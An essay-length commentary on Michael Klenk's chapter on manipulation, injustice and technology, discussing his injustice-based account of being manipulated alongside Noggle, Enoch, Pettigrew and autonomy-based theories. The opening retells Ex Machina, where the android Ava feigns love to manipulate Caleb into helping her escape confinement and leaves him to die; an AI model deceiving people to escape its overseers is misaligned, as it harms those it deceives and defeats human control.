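# Michael Klenk's chapter "Manipulation, Injustice, and Technology"

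## What the chapter asks, and the ideas it starts from

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, the philosopher Michael Klenk asks what it is to be manipulated and whether technology can manipulate people. It appeared in 2022 as the sixth chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a collection Klenk edited with Fleur Jongepier. He argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can contribute to such an injustice without having intentions.

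The chapter opens with an example from the 2014 film *Ex Machina*. Caleb, a software engineer, meets Ava, an android whose creator keeps her locked up. Ava understands what Caleb needs and wants, and feigns romantic feelings for him. Caleb falls in love and helps her escape, and she then leaves him to die. If a human had done this, few people would hesitate to say that Caleb was manipulated. Ava's case is less clear, because manipulation seems to require intentions and she may have none. Klenk sets this doubt aside and asks what happened to Caleb. The same question can be asked about people affected by much simpler technology, such as a care robot, the recommender system that picks a user's next video, or even a road underpass.

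Klenk was an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology when the chapter came out, and has been professor of practical philosophy at the University of Technology Nuremberg since 2026, according to that university. The chapter appears in an open-access volume of 20 chapters in four parts, in the part on conceptual questions. The volume grew out of a planned workshop that the pandemic prevented. The editors replaced it with ten online sessions in which the contributors discussed each other's drafts, and several of the objections that Klenk answers in the chapter's notes came from fellow contributors. In *Introduction and overview of chapters*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) present the volume as the first to address the philosophy of online manipulation explicitly. They complain that writers on the subject often merely stipulate that some technology is manipulative, and sometimes go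 on to assume that it must therefore be immoral.

### Two questions about manipulation, and a third

That complaint conflates two issues that the philosopher Robert Noggle separates in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, substantially revised in March 2026). In Noggle's example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another, and giving her reasons has not worked. Irving might charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or get her to doubt her own judgement. People call all of these tactics manipulation.

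The identification question is which influences are manipulative and what, if anything, they have in common. Most theories hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, that it tricks the target, or that it exerts pressure short of coercion. Each fits some of Irving's tactics better than others. Nagging, for instance, tricks nobody, and it is hard to nag someone without their noticing.

The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, when it is wrong, why. Few philosophers think it is wrong in all circumstances. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving manipulates her into saying where, he seems justified. Many would still call his act pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but other considerations outweigh that wrong. Some philosophers say manipulation is wrong because of the harm it does, and others because it treats a person as a device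 to be operated.

A further, very common explanation appeals to autonomy. People are autonomous when they govern their lives by their own choices and reasons, and manipulation seems to interfere with that. The link is disputed, and Klenk does not base his argument on it.

Noggle's two questions are connected, since any account of why manipulation is wrong presupposes some view of what it is. Both concern the influence and the person who exerts it. Klenk mainly asks a third question, about the person being influenced, which is what it is to be manipulated. The answer also affects the evaluation question. If somebody's behaviour is manipulated only if an injustice makes it so, then everyone who has been manipulated has been wronged in at least some respect, perhaps a trivial one. We can then explain the victim's complaint without separately showing that they suffered harm or lost autonomy.

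### Manipulative and manipulated behaviour

Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour, which is what a manipulator does, from what he calls manipulated behaviour, which is the result in the person manipulated and includes beliefs, desires and emotions as well as actions. The word "manipulation" can refer to either because, like many nouns ending in "-ion", it can mean a process or its result, a point Klenk takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Most of the literature deals with the process. Klenk suggests that the chapter may be the first work to make the distinction explicit, but he credits T. M. Wilkinson, who wrote about nudging in 2013, with already relying on it. Wilkinson warned that it may be premature to assume that manipulative action leads to manipulated action.

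Half of the distinction is easy to accept, because attempts at manipulation can fail. Klenk's earlier article *(Online) manipulation* (2021) describes a car seller who plays on a buyer's pride by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think of the car. The buyer sees through it. Klenk insists that the seller has still acted manipulatively, since the nature of the act cannot depend on how alert the buyer is, but a buyer who walks away has not been manipulated.

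The other half is that a person can be manipulated even though nobody has behaved manipulatively. The argument about technology depends on this half, which is far less obvious than the first. Klenk acknowledges in a note that he only assumes it when he first draws the distinction, and he argues for it later.

Klenk thinks a separate account of the manipulated person is necessary because manipulated behaviour has no distinctive features. People fall in love, get angry, cry, buy a new television or come to believe that an election was rigged, with or without a manipulator's influence. Caleb's feelings for Ava might have been just the same had she been sincere. So whatever makes a state of mind manipulated must lie in how it came about.

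That is convincing, but it does not yet show that a theory of the manipulator is no help. One could accept all of it and still define manipulated behaviour as behaviour that somebody's manipulative act has brought about, which is also a fact about its history. Klenk does not discuss this simple definition directly, but his remark that a description of the manipulator's attitude conveys "next to nothing about the manipulatee" is the start of a reply. The definition would also decide the case of Caleb in advance, since if Ava cannot act manipulatively, Caleb cannot have been manipulated, whatever else was done to him. Whether this counts against the definition depends on how strong the independent case is for saying that Caleb was manipulated.

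### The negligence account

For the manipulator's side Klenk already had a theory. The chapter calls manipulation a kind of negligence in revealing reasons to others, and the 2021 article gives the exact definition. One person, M, aims to manipulate another, S, if and only if two conditions hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of a certain method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

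The second condition concerns why M picks the method. A typical manipulator would have picked it even if it had revealed nothing, though the manipulator need not consciously think this. M need not wish S harm, hide anything, or want S to have a false belief.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, another 2021 paper, gives the example of a school cafeteria. The manager knows that children eat more of whatever stands in certain places, and puts the healthy food there. The children have good reason to eat it, and the manager may care a great deal about their health. On this account the arrangement is still manipulative, because the manager chose it for its effectiveness and not to show the children why they should eat healthy food. Putting up a poster because it explains nutrition would not be manipulative.

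Klenk developed the account in opposition to Noggle's 1996 theory, in which a manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks right for them. The cafeteria manager is not trying to make anyone reason badly, though the children may do so as a side effect. The older theory has even more trouble with a politician who cares nothing for the environment, discovers that voters do, and wins office by giving them good arguments for protecting it. The voters' beliefs don't fall short of any standard. Klenk still counts the politician as manipulative, because she would have used any other means that seemed equally effective.

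Not everyone will share that verdict, since the voters heard good arguments and accepted them. But even someone who agrees about the politician may well hesitate over whether the voters were manipulated, and the definition does not settle the question. Klenk concedes in *(Online) manipulation* that the account does not explain what it is to be manipulated and needs a companion theory that does. The chapter is meant to supply that theory.

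Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. A liar intends to communicate something false, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, so long as it has the desired effect. Similarly, Klenk thinks manipulators have no particular wish to hide people's reasons from them, and will even point those reasons out when that is the most effective thing to do.

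Klenk's account sets few conditions for manipulation, so it counts many kinds of influence as manipulative. He accepts that this includes very many commercial dealings, because sellers seldom choose a pitch to show buyers what reasons they have, and that coercion may also be a form of manipulation. He replies in the 2021 article that "manipulative" need not be a term of blame. Careless influence may often be permissible, as when parents steer children who are too young to follow reasons.

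This reply is in tension with the chapter's later argument, where the same carelessness breaches a norm and is therefore an injustice, at least "insofar as norms legislate attention toward revealing reasons to others". The two halves of Klenk's theory fit together only where such a norm applies, because the manipulator then wrongs the target. Without one, an influence can meet the 2021 definition of manipulation without wronging anyone, and the target's behaviour is then not manipulated by the chapter's standard, even if the influence worked.

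Klenk has since renamed the account "the indifference view", starting with a 2023 paper on algorithmic transparency (abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers). In *Rethinking Manipulation*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, Klenk (2024) explains that "carelessness" kept suggesting lazy people, when the typical manipulator is a careful schemer. The manipulator is indifferent to one specific thing, whether the influence reveals reasons.

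The definition changed along with the label. The 2021 definition refers to what M aims at and disregards, which seems to require that M have a mind. In the 2024 version, an influence is manipulative if it serves some goal and the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. The goal can now be just a function, such as keeping users on a site. YouTube's "watch next" system has a function of that kind, and the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain which videos it offers. In the chapter, which predates this revision, Klenk is undecided about whether a machine can be manipulative.

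### How much discussion the chapter has had

Klenk's theory of the manipulator has received most of the attention. The Delft research portal lists nine citations for *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) and 38 for *(Online) manipulation*. An older list, PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for the chapter, has three entries, all written or co-edited by Klenk: the 2023 paper on transparency, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, and the volume that contains the chapter.

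Other writers who discuss Klenk's work tend to draw on the article rather than this chapter. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) combines the idea of careless influence with the rival view that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk would resist this combination, since he has argued at length that manipulation can be open. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the negligence account both as a definition of manipulation and as a way of dealing with algorithms. Its bibliography includes the volume and three of its chapters, but not this one. LMU Munich's *International Symposium* on manipulation gave a day each to the theories of Noggle, Shlomo Cohen and Klenk, and the programme listed the indifference view for Klenk's day.

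A search for reviews of the volume also turns up only catalogue entries and bookshop pages. Little published criticism of the thesis about being manipulated is easy to find, and some of the most direct is in the chapter's own notes, where Klenk replies to the other contributors.

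## Manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice

On Klenk's theory, behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. He calls this the explanationist-normative account. It is "explanationist" because whether behaviour is manipulated depends on how it came about, and "normative" because that history must include a wrong.

In this definition, "if" means that an injustice is sufficient for manipulation: whenever one explains a person's belief, desire, emotion or action in the relevant sense, that person has been manipulated. "Only if" means that an injustice is also necessary, so nobody is manipulated without suffering a wrong. "Because" adds that the injustice is what makes the behaviour manipulated. This is a further condition, since a symptom could be present in all and only cases of manipulation without being what manipulation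 consists in.

Klenk defines an injustice as the violation of a right or entitlement, which need not be serious or political. His examples range from the right to bodily integrity to a citizen's entitlement to factual reporting in the media. He does not say which entitlements people have, so how many cases count as manipulation depends on the theory of justice one adds to his account. The remaining phrase, "explained in the relevant sense", causes most of the difficulties.

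### Othello

Klenk's main example is Shakespeare's Othello. Iago, whom Othello trusts, plants evidence that Othello's wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Othello believes it, flies into a rage and kills her.

Klenk describes the wrong done to Othello in two ways. Early in the chapter, he says that Iago lied and so frustrated Othello's entitlement to truth. In his fuller analysis, the wrong is negligence about reasons. Iago planned carefully but did not care whether Othello saw any real reasons. If a norm requires such care, Iago broke it and wronged Othello.

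This violation leads Othello to a false belief and unwarranted anger, which are therefore manipulated mental states. Since the belief was crucial to the killing, Klenk counts the killing as manipulated behaviour too. An action thus counts as manipulated because of the mental state behind it, though Klenk does not say how large a part that state must play. He also draws no conclusion about how far Othello is to blame.

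Klenk then changes the story so that Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is now true, yet he could still complain that he came to it in a bad way. So even a true belief can be manipulated. The variant also counts against one of Klenk's own descriptions of the wrong, that Iago violates Othello's entitlement to truth, since Othello now has the truth. Iago still violates an entitlement not to be deceived about the evidence, or to be shown real reasons.

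### Is an injustice necessary?

Klenk uses a case without injustice to show that manipulation requires one. Suppose Iago had been honest, and Othello had come to the same false belief through a bad dream or the onset of insanity. Othello's fate would still be tragic, but nobody would say he was manipulated.

That is surely right, but the dream removes Iago's scheme along with the injustice, so someone who thinks that manipulated behaviour is simply whatever a manipulator's scheme brings about will agree. Separating the two views requires a case in which the scheme succeeds and wrongs nobody.

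Klenk considers several possible counterexamples: flirting to make someone desire you, sulking to get a partner's attention, and manipulating a consenting subject in an experiment. He answers that an injustice can be trivial, and that an influence can be acceptable overall and still contain an injustice. If flirting results in manipulated behaviour, he argues, it does so because the flirting was manipulative, and that was a small wrong.

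Nathan Wildman, another contributor to the volume, suggested a harder case. Iago and Othello are playing chess. Iago makes a series of moves to convince Othello that he will attack on the queen's side. Othello builds up his defences there, Iago attacks on the king's side, and Othello loses. Klenk denies that Othello was manipulated, rather than looking for a small injustice in the case. His reason is that Iago kept to the rules and no norm within the game requires a player to care whether the opponent recognises his reasons. Perhaps Othello was fooled or duped instead.

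It is hard to see what could count as a counterexample, because Klenk can look for a minor wrong in any case that seems like manipulation and withdraw the label if he finds none. The claim is testable only if one can establish what someone is entitled to without first deciding whether anyone was manipulated. This is easy for chess, because the rules are public. But flirting has conventions too, and both people usually know that it involves some teasing and display. If Iago wrongs nobody by keeping to the rules of chess, it is unclear why a flirt who keeps to the conventions commits even a small injustice.

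The consenting subject is a harder case. Klenk's reply suits wrongs that other considerations outweigh, such as a white lie that spares somebody's feelings. But consent normally waives the right. When a patient consents to surgery, for example, the surgeon does not commit an assault that the benefits then justify. So if a woman gives informed consent to an experimenter manipulating her mood, it is hard to say which of her entitlements he violates, even if the manipulation succeeds. Klenk could deny that she was manipulated, or hold that nobody can waive the entitlement in question, but either answer would need an argument that the chapter does not contain.

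### Is an injustice enough?

If any injustice in the history of a mental state made it manipulated, far too many mental states would count as manipulated. Klenk uses two cases to rule this out. In one, somebody is not thanked when they should be, and becomes acutely aware of wanting thanks. If withholding thanks is an injustice, it has in some sense caused the desire. Klenk replies that the desire was probably there all along and that the slight only drew attention to it.

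The other case comes from David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), which argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions shaped it "in the appropriate way". Klenk models his own account on this view. In the example, a kidnapper keeps someone for years in a room that contains a piano and little else. The captive develops a love of playing that lasts after her release. The kidnapping helped cause this love, but it does not seem to make it less autonomous.

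On Klenk's counterfactual test, a person is manipulated only if the mental state would not have arisen without the injustice. Someone who already had that mental state, or would have had it "in similar circumstances minus the injustice", was not manipulated.

Whether the captive was manipulated depends on which circumstances count as similar. Without the kidnapping, she would have gone on with her ordinary life and might never have touched a piano. On that comparison, her love of it did require the injustice. Klenk must have another comparison in mind, such as a voluntary stay in the same room, where she would also have taken up the piano. But a similar comparison implies that Othello was not manipulated either. If Iago were honestly mistaken and the evidence misleading by accident, Othello would see and hear the same things without any injustice, and he would believe exactly the same thing.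 Klenk admits that he has not worked out the conditions for a relevant explanation. He suggests only that an injustice far back in the causal chain is not enough, but the kidnapping is not especially far back.

One of Enoch's two conditions is that the injustice must typically be done to the person whose preference it shapes. Klenk's examples meet this condition, but his definition omits it, and he should add it. A passer-by who sees the police beat a stranger may become angry and join a protest. The passer-by would not have become angry without the beating, but the police have not manipulated the passer-by.

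Enoch also requires that the shaping of the preference be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances. He thinks the captive's love of the piano fails this condition, because the injustice of her confinement is "entirely tangential" to it. Deception is harder to square with the condition. Enoch says that if someone lies to a young musician about her prospects, and she comes to prefer philosophy as a result, an injustice has shaped her preference. Yet a teacher who told her the same thing by honest mistake would have had the same effect on her.

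Enoch says it is unclear how to deal with "deviant" causal chains, in which a cause produces its effect in the wrong way. He settles for the phrase "in the appropriate way", for intuitions about how the injustice is involved, and for the fact that people often recognise a deviant chain when they see one.

Enoch's account is more flexible than Klenk's in other respects. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more the injustice dominated the preference's history. A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway. Klenk's definition does not allow for degrees, and it concerns how a mental state was formed, which later reflection cannot change. If Desdemona had been unfaithful and Othello had later confirmed it for himself, his belief would apparently still count as manipulated.

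### Coercion, resentment and beliefs that were coming anyway

The next three tests of Klenk's definition build on remarks by Klenk and Enoch, but neither Klenk nor his critics proposed them.

A robber points a gun at a woman, and she hands over her wallet. Enoch mentions such a case to show that consent under threat does not make the wallet the robber's. The case is also awkward for Klenk, whose definition implies that the woman has been manipulated, because the threat violates her rights and explains why she hands over a wallet she would otherwise have kept. Many people would call this coercion instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces Irving's tactics as what he might try if he is unwilling to use coercion or force. In the main text, Klenk treats coercion as a different form of influence, which can make a preference non-autonomous without making it manipulated. But in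 a note, his examples of what an injustice can cause include someone who feels threatened and gives in to illegitimate demands.

Klenk could accept that coercion is one kind of manipulation. To keep them apart, he would need a further condition, and Enoch's distinction between shaping people's preferences and shaping their options suggests one. Perhaps an injustice must affect the attitudes that guide a person's choice, and not merely the options. This would exclude the robbery, because the woman still prefers keeping her wallet to losing it, and the robber has only made keeping it dangerous. But a man who gives in to his partner's sulking for the sake of peace may not have changed his preferences either, and Klenk needs sulking to count as manipulation.

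The day after the robbery, the woman resents what the robber did. She would not feel this if he had left her alone, he did the injustice to her, and her resentment is as sensitive to that injustice as any mental state could be. Her resentment therefore passes Klenk's test and would meet both of Enoch's conditions, but nobody would say that the robber had manipulated her into resenting him. Klenk might reply, as he does about the withheld thanks, that she was always disposed to resent such treatment. But Othello may always have been disposed to jealousy, and Iago still manipulated him.

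A better repair would exempt mental states in which people respond to an injustice as an injustice. Othello is not doing that, since he has no idea what Iago is up to. The exemption would need some care, because if a provocateur insults a man to make him throw a punch, the man responds to a real wrong but still seems to have been manipulated. Klenk could say that the injustice that explains the punch is the provocateur's use of the insult to control the man, which the man is not responding to.

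Finally, suppose that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and that a letter proving it will reach Othello in the morning. Iago's planted evidence convinces him the night before. Othello would have had the belief within hours anyway, so in a sense it did not require the injustice, and Klenk's test then implies that he was not manipulated. That seems wrong, at least until the letter comes. In a related case, where a preference has an unjust cause and another cause, each sufficient by itself, Enoch finds it plausible that the preference may still be autonomous, but here the letter has not yet caused anything.

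One could describe the belief more narrowly, as the one Othello forms that night based on Iago's evidence, and that belief does require the scheme. But if one describes the captive's love of the piano just as narrowly, as a love that began in that room, it requires the kidnapping. Klenk would do better to ask how the injustice actually produced the mental state than what would have happened without it.

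### Pettigrew's objections to Enoch

In the short note *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2024) raises two objections to Enoch's criterion. He does not discuss Klenk, but the objections may also apply to Klenk, who takes so much from Enoch. Neither a journal version of the note nor a reply to it is easy to find.

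Pettigrew's main example is a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He faces attacks in the street, police intimidation and job insecurity. He realises he cannot end any of this by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value the collective work so much that he would now choose it even if he could overturn the oppression alone. Oppression led directly to this preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call choices based on it nonautonomous.

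The example also applies to Klenk's account, and if anything it is a stronger objection there. The man's preference is the kind of mental state that the account covers, and the oppression violates his rights. Without the oppression he would have had no reason to join the group, so the preference seems to require the injustice. But it would be very odd to say that he had been manipulated into valuing collective action. Klenk could reply that the man might have learned the same thing from a flood or some other shared misfortune. This reply again relies on the comparison with similar circumstances, which raises the same problem in Othello's case.

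Pettigrew's other example is less of a problem for Klenk. In an imagined society, boys grow up without criticism or restriction because people think men have innate moral wisdom. Girls receive what many would consider a good upbringing, with plenty of freedom but also criticism when they are selfish or cruel. The women end up with sounder values than the men, and Pettigrew is reluctant to say that these values lack autonomy, even though the society is unjust. Klenk can say that much of the injustice lies in the unequal treatment and the low opinion of women behind it. The women's values would be the same if the society corrected this by bringing up boys as it brings up girls. But their values would differ if it instead left girls as unchecked as boys, so Klenk would still have to say which correction is relevant.

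The second objection is that Enoch's account threatens to be circular. Whether a society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, leaving aside preferences that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's view, whether preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew imagines a society whose roles for women require care for others and whose roles for men reward self-interest. Both sexes develop moderate preferences to match, and the society satisfies them all. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter about whether the society is oppressive.

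The circularity arises for Klenk only if deciding whether there has been an injustice requires knowing whether anyone's preferences are manipulated. It does not in Othello's case, because Iago's deception wrongs him whatever he prefers. The society that satisfies the preferences it creates is a real problem, because there may be no separate violation. Klenk's account would also be circular if he said that the violated right was simply the right not to be manipulated. Enoch guards against the parallel mistake by ruling out any injustice that consists in the loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain.

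Pettigrew (2026) has since proposed a way to tell the cases apart in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, which *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* accepted in May. Pettigrew asks which mechanisms of forming preferences under unjust pressure leave a person able to give effective consent. A post for general readers with the same title, on the Blog of the APA (2026), gives the example of Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape social and material penalties. Raising the child changes how Holt sees it. For instance, play that had seemed dull and repetitive now seems part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective, because the new preference came from attention to parenting itself. By contrast, when people adopt a preference for fear of punishment, or because an unjust society has deprived them of other ways of thinking,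 they have much less room for the free exercise of agency, or fewer resources for it.

Pettigrew does not apply this idea to manipulation, but it classifies most of the cases above better than Klenk's counterfactual test does. The captive came to love the piano by playing it, and the activist came to value collective work by doing it. Iago, by contrast, controlled the evidence Othello had, and the letter on its way makes no difference to that. The robbed woman came to feel resentment by attending to what the robber did. Her handing over the wallet remains a problem, because a threat also leaves her little room to decide for herself, so the proposal does not separate coercion from manipulation. It would also commit Klenk to relying on autonomy, which he hopes to avoid, since room for the free exercise of agency is very close to what most philosophers mean by that term.

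## Why Klenk looks to injustice and not to autonomy

Most people who object to manipulation would probably begin with autonomy rather than rights. They would say that Iago took over Othello's decisions, so that Othello was no longer running his own life. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) develops this idea for online technology, and Klenk had argued against it well before he wrote the chapter.

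### The case for autonomy

They define manipulation as influencing people's decision-making intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Online manipulation is manipulation through information technology, which is well suited to it because data profiles reveal a person's weak points and a website can adapt to each visitor. One of their examples is a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

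Susser and colleagues think that autonomous people can deliberate about their options and act on the result, and that they would endorse their own motives on reflection. Manipulation can undermine autonomy by leading people towards ends they have not chosen, as when a countdown clock hurries a shopper into a purchase. It can also lead them to act for reasons that are not authentically their own, since they do not know what is influencing them.

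The autonomy account explains why people can resent a manipulator who has done them good. Suppose someone covertly gets a man to eat better and exercise more, as he had always wanted to. He is healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does. Susser and colleagues compare him to someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, and who is pleased but also suspicious. They hold that manipulation always does some harm of this kind, although a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify it.

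### Cordula and the Breakthrough app

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. They read Susser and colleagues as claiming a conceptual link between manipulation and reduced autonomy, like the one between being a bachelor and being unmarried. Klenk and Hancock think any link is at best empirical, like the fact that most bottles are plastic. If so, showing that a technology manipulates its users does not show that it makes them less autonomous, and researchers would have to test for that separately.

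Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, whose maker, Johannes, values autonomy above everything else. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped them, and prompts users to reconsider them, partly in light of what its algorithm classifies as good reasons. Cordula, an avid user, stops seeing several old friends because those friendships now seem merely conventional to her, and prepares for a triathlon instead. She responds to reasons and endorses her new life on reflection, so she counts as autonomous on both theories of autonomy they consider. Yet they think she seems manipulated, because the app's influence on her is overpowering and illegitimate.

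It is doubtful that Cordula is manipulated. Susser and colleagues can say that she is not, since nothing about the influence appears to be hidden. More awkwardly, Klenk's own theory of the manipulator also suggests that she is not. On that theory, a manipulator does not care about showing people their reasons, but Johannes built the app to do so. And if the influence really is overpowering, it is natural to worry about Cordula's autonomy as well.

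It is also unclear whether Cordula is manipulated on the chapter's own account, which requires an injustice to her that explains her new preferences. Her friends may have been wronged, but that is not an injustice to her. She chose the app, and it does what Johannes designed it to do. The chapter remarks in passing that she would not have expected the app to change her life so much, so perhaps Johannes owed his users a warning. That is the best candidate for an injustice, but it means Cordula signed up without knowing something important, and a defender of the autonomy view would say that this made her choice less autonomous. The example would then no longer show manipulation without any loss of autonomy.

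Klenk and Hancock also have a more general and more persuasive argument, which does not depend on Cordula. When someone endorses an action on reflection, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to accept her grounds for endorsing it, and so on without end. Manipulation can enter at any point, and a theory that demanded an authentic basis at every step would leave nobody autonomous. We could stop the regress by stipulating that an autonomous person's motives must not result from manipulation, but then we would have to know what manipulation is before we could say who is autonomous, so we could not define manipulation by loss of autonomy.

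Klenk cites the philosopher Sarah Buss to support the view that autonomy can survive manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her argument, manipulators do not take away their victims' choices, and typically rely on the victims to choose. The entry's reply is that false beliefs reduce people's ability to achieve ends they have chosen autonomously, as when Othello, meaning to punish a guilty wife, killed an innocent one. A defender of autonomy can therefore still argue that manipulation undermines it, even when the victim makes his own decision.

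### Deep oppression

The chapter's main argument against relying on autonomy concerns adaptive preferences. A preference is adaptive if a person formed it when they found that the alternative was out of reach, and would keep it even if the alternative became available. The usual example is La Fontaine's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Klenk takes more serious cases from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work on women in India. After years in an abusive marriage, Vasanti thought that abuse was a normal part of a woman's life. Jayamma earned less than men for more demanding factory work, and accepted this as the way things were. Severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme raised the matter with them.

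Many theories of autonomy treat conflict within a person as a sign that she lacks autonomy. On Harry Frankfurt's influential version, a desire is someone's own if she also wants to have it and to act on it. But sufficiently thorough oppression removes the conflict. Enoch imagines a woman who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who identifies completely with this preference. By Frankfurt's test, she would be more autonomous than a woman who still had doubts, although it seems that the oppression has just gone further in her case.

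Enoch judges whether a preference is autonomous by its history rather than its content, and a social order that violates the woman's rights has shaped her preference. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love, where nobody expected it of her, and her choice could well be autonomous. Conversely, if someone used unjust means to improve a person's preferences, the new ones would be good but still not fully that person's own.

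Nussbaum's cases, as Klenk presents them, suit this argument less well than Enoch's case does. Enoch separates adaptive preferences from false beliefs and from making the best of bad options. Vasanti and the women in Andhra Pradesh seem mainly to have had false beliefs about what is normal and about their own health. Jayamma did not waste energy lamenting what she could not change, but she may have preferred equal pay all along. These cases are therefore not clear examples of inner harmony, though Klenk can still use them because his theory covers beliefs as well as preferences.

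Klenk adopts Enoch's explanation but argues that it actually explains manipulation. For Enoch, injustice is one of several sources of an autonomy deficit, along with false beliefs and inner conflict. Klenk sees no reason to explain corrupted preferences differently from corrupted beliefs and emotions. He also thinks that manipulation and lack of autonomy only partly overlap. He treats coercion as a separate influence, and he suggests that some manipulated people may be fully autonomous, though he admits that this suggestion is controversial.

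Enoch is unlikely to welcome the reinterpretation. When he criticises theories that count coercion and manipulation among the things that undermine autonomy, he remarks that it is unclear in what sense the deeply oppressed are necessarily manipulated. His doubt seems right about Vasanti. Her husband abused her and she came to expect it, but nobody need have steered her towards that belief. Klenk can say that she was manipulated without a manipulator, but he has to establish that this is possible, and her case is weak evidence for it.

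Even if Vasanti was manipulated, her case does not show that manipulation can leave autonomy intact. Enoch argues that inner harmony is not enough for autonomy, and on his account women like her are not fully autonomous. If an unjust history makes a preference manipulated, as Klenk says, and the same history makes it less autonomous, as Enoch says, then every manipulated preference is less than fully autonomous, a connection Klenk denies.

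Klenk could reply that, on Enoch's view, a preference can regain its autonomy if its owner later understands and endorses it, while it still counts as manipulated on Klenk's definition. Some manipulated preferences could then be autonomous, but they would be the ones that people had examined and accepted, and were least likely to complain about.

### Emotion and self-interest

Klenk deals more quickly with two other rivals. One links manipulation to forming attitudes emotionally or without reflection. He answers that Othello could have reached his belief through a perfectly rational assessment of the planted evidence, and that quick emotional judgements are often sensible, such as when someone must decide fast in a familiar setting. Othello's jealousy makes him an odd example, but the point holds, because a calm accountant whom a colleague misleads with forged invoices has also been manipulated.

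On the other rival account, manipulated attitudes work against the victim's interests or aims. Klenk imagines a nudge, a small change in how options are presented, that keeps him from booking a transatlantic flight. The nudge may serve his aim of living carbon-neutrally and still be manipulative. Susser and colleagues would agree that manipulation can help people reach their goals. They would locate the harm in the decision process, whereas Klenk locates a wrong in the nudger's failure to care whether the nudge reveals any reasons. Both views can explain the example, so it does not favour injustice over autonomy.

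### The argument from disagreement

Klenk also argues indirectly, from the fact that people cannot agree on what manipulation is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers and laypeople disagree widely about what makes something manipulation.
2. A single condition makes behaviour manipulated.
3. If that condition is not injustice but, say, deception or loss of autonomy, then many people's beliefs about it are false.
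4. Humans evolved to be fairly good at recognising when others cheat them, and manipulation is a form of cheating, so error on this scale is unlikely.
5. The condition is therefore injustice, and people with different theories may all have been responding to it.

Klenk's evidence about laypeople comes from an experiment he ran with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock, which was unpublished when the chapter came out. Participants read short descriptions of standard cases, such as Othello's, and assessed whether the victim was deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. They regarded the cases as manipulation but disagreed significantly about the underlying condition. The chapter gives no numbers for the experiment, including how many people took part.

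Injustice was not one of the four options, so the results cannot show that participants were responding to it. The options are also compatible with each other. Othello, for example, was deceived, harmed and played, and he was unaware of what was influencing him. Two people who emphasise different options may have the same idea of manipulation.

A more serious problem is that the argument counts against Klenk's own view. If injustice is the condition, everyone who thinks it is deception, harm or unconscious influence is wrong, so the error is at least as widespread as on the rival theories. Klenk concedes in a note that if deception were the right answer, the people who gave it would be correct, but on his theory none of the four answers is correct.

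Klenk could say that people recognise manipulation by detecting injustice, and go wrong only when they try to explain it. But someone who defines manipulation by deception could say the same about deception. Klenk also makes this reply harder to use when he rejects the objection that evolution might have selected for applying the concept correctly without understanding it. Calling something deception has different consequences from calling it a loss of autonomy, so he thinks evolutionary pressure would also have favoured understanding correctly what makes something manipulation. If so, it is puzzling that so few people mention injustice.

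The second step is also open to doubt. Perhaps several conditions are each sufficient for manipulation, and people who name different ones are all correct. Klenk replies that this pluralism leaves open which conditions are sufficient and what is necessary for manipulation, and that a simpler theory is more likely to be true.

The reply is weaker now than it was in 2022. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Influences count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble clear cases, in which someone operates another person like a mechanism. The relevant features include exploiting psychological weaknesses and lacking transparency, but no set of them is both necessary and sufficient. This gives pluralism a structure and makes disagreement about the definition unsurprising. Klenk's theory is simpler only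 in wording, because "injustice" covers a different wrong for each right that can be violated.

### Why being manipulated is a complaint

On Klenk's account, every manipulated person suffers some pro tanto wrong. So if a nudge keeps a man from taking a flight, he can object to how the nudger treated him, even if he lost no autonomy and is glad he stayed home.

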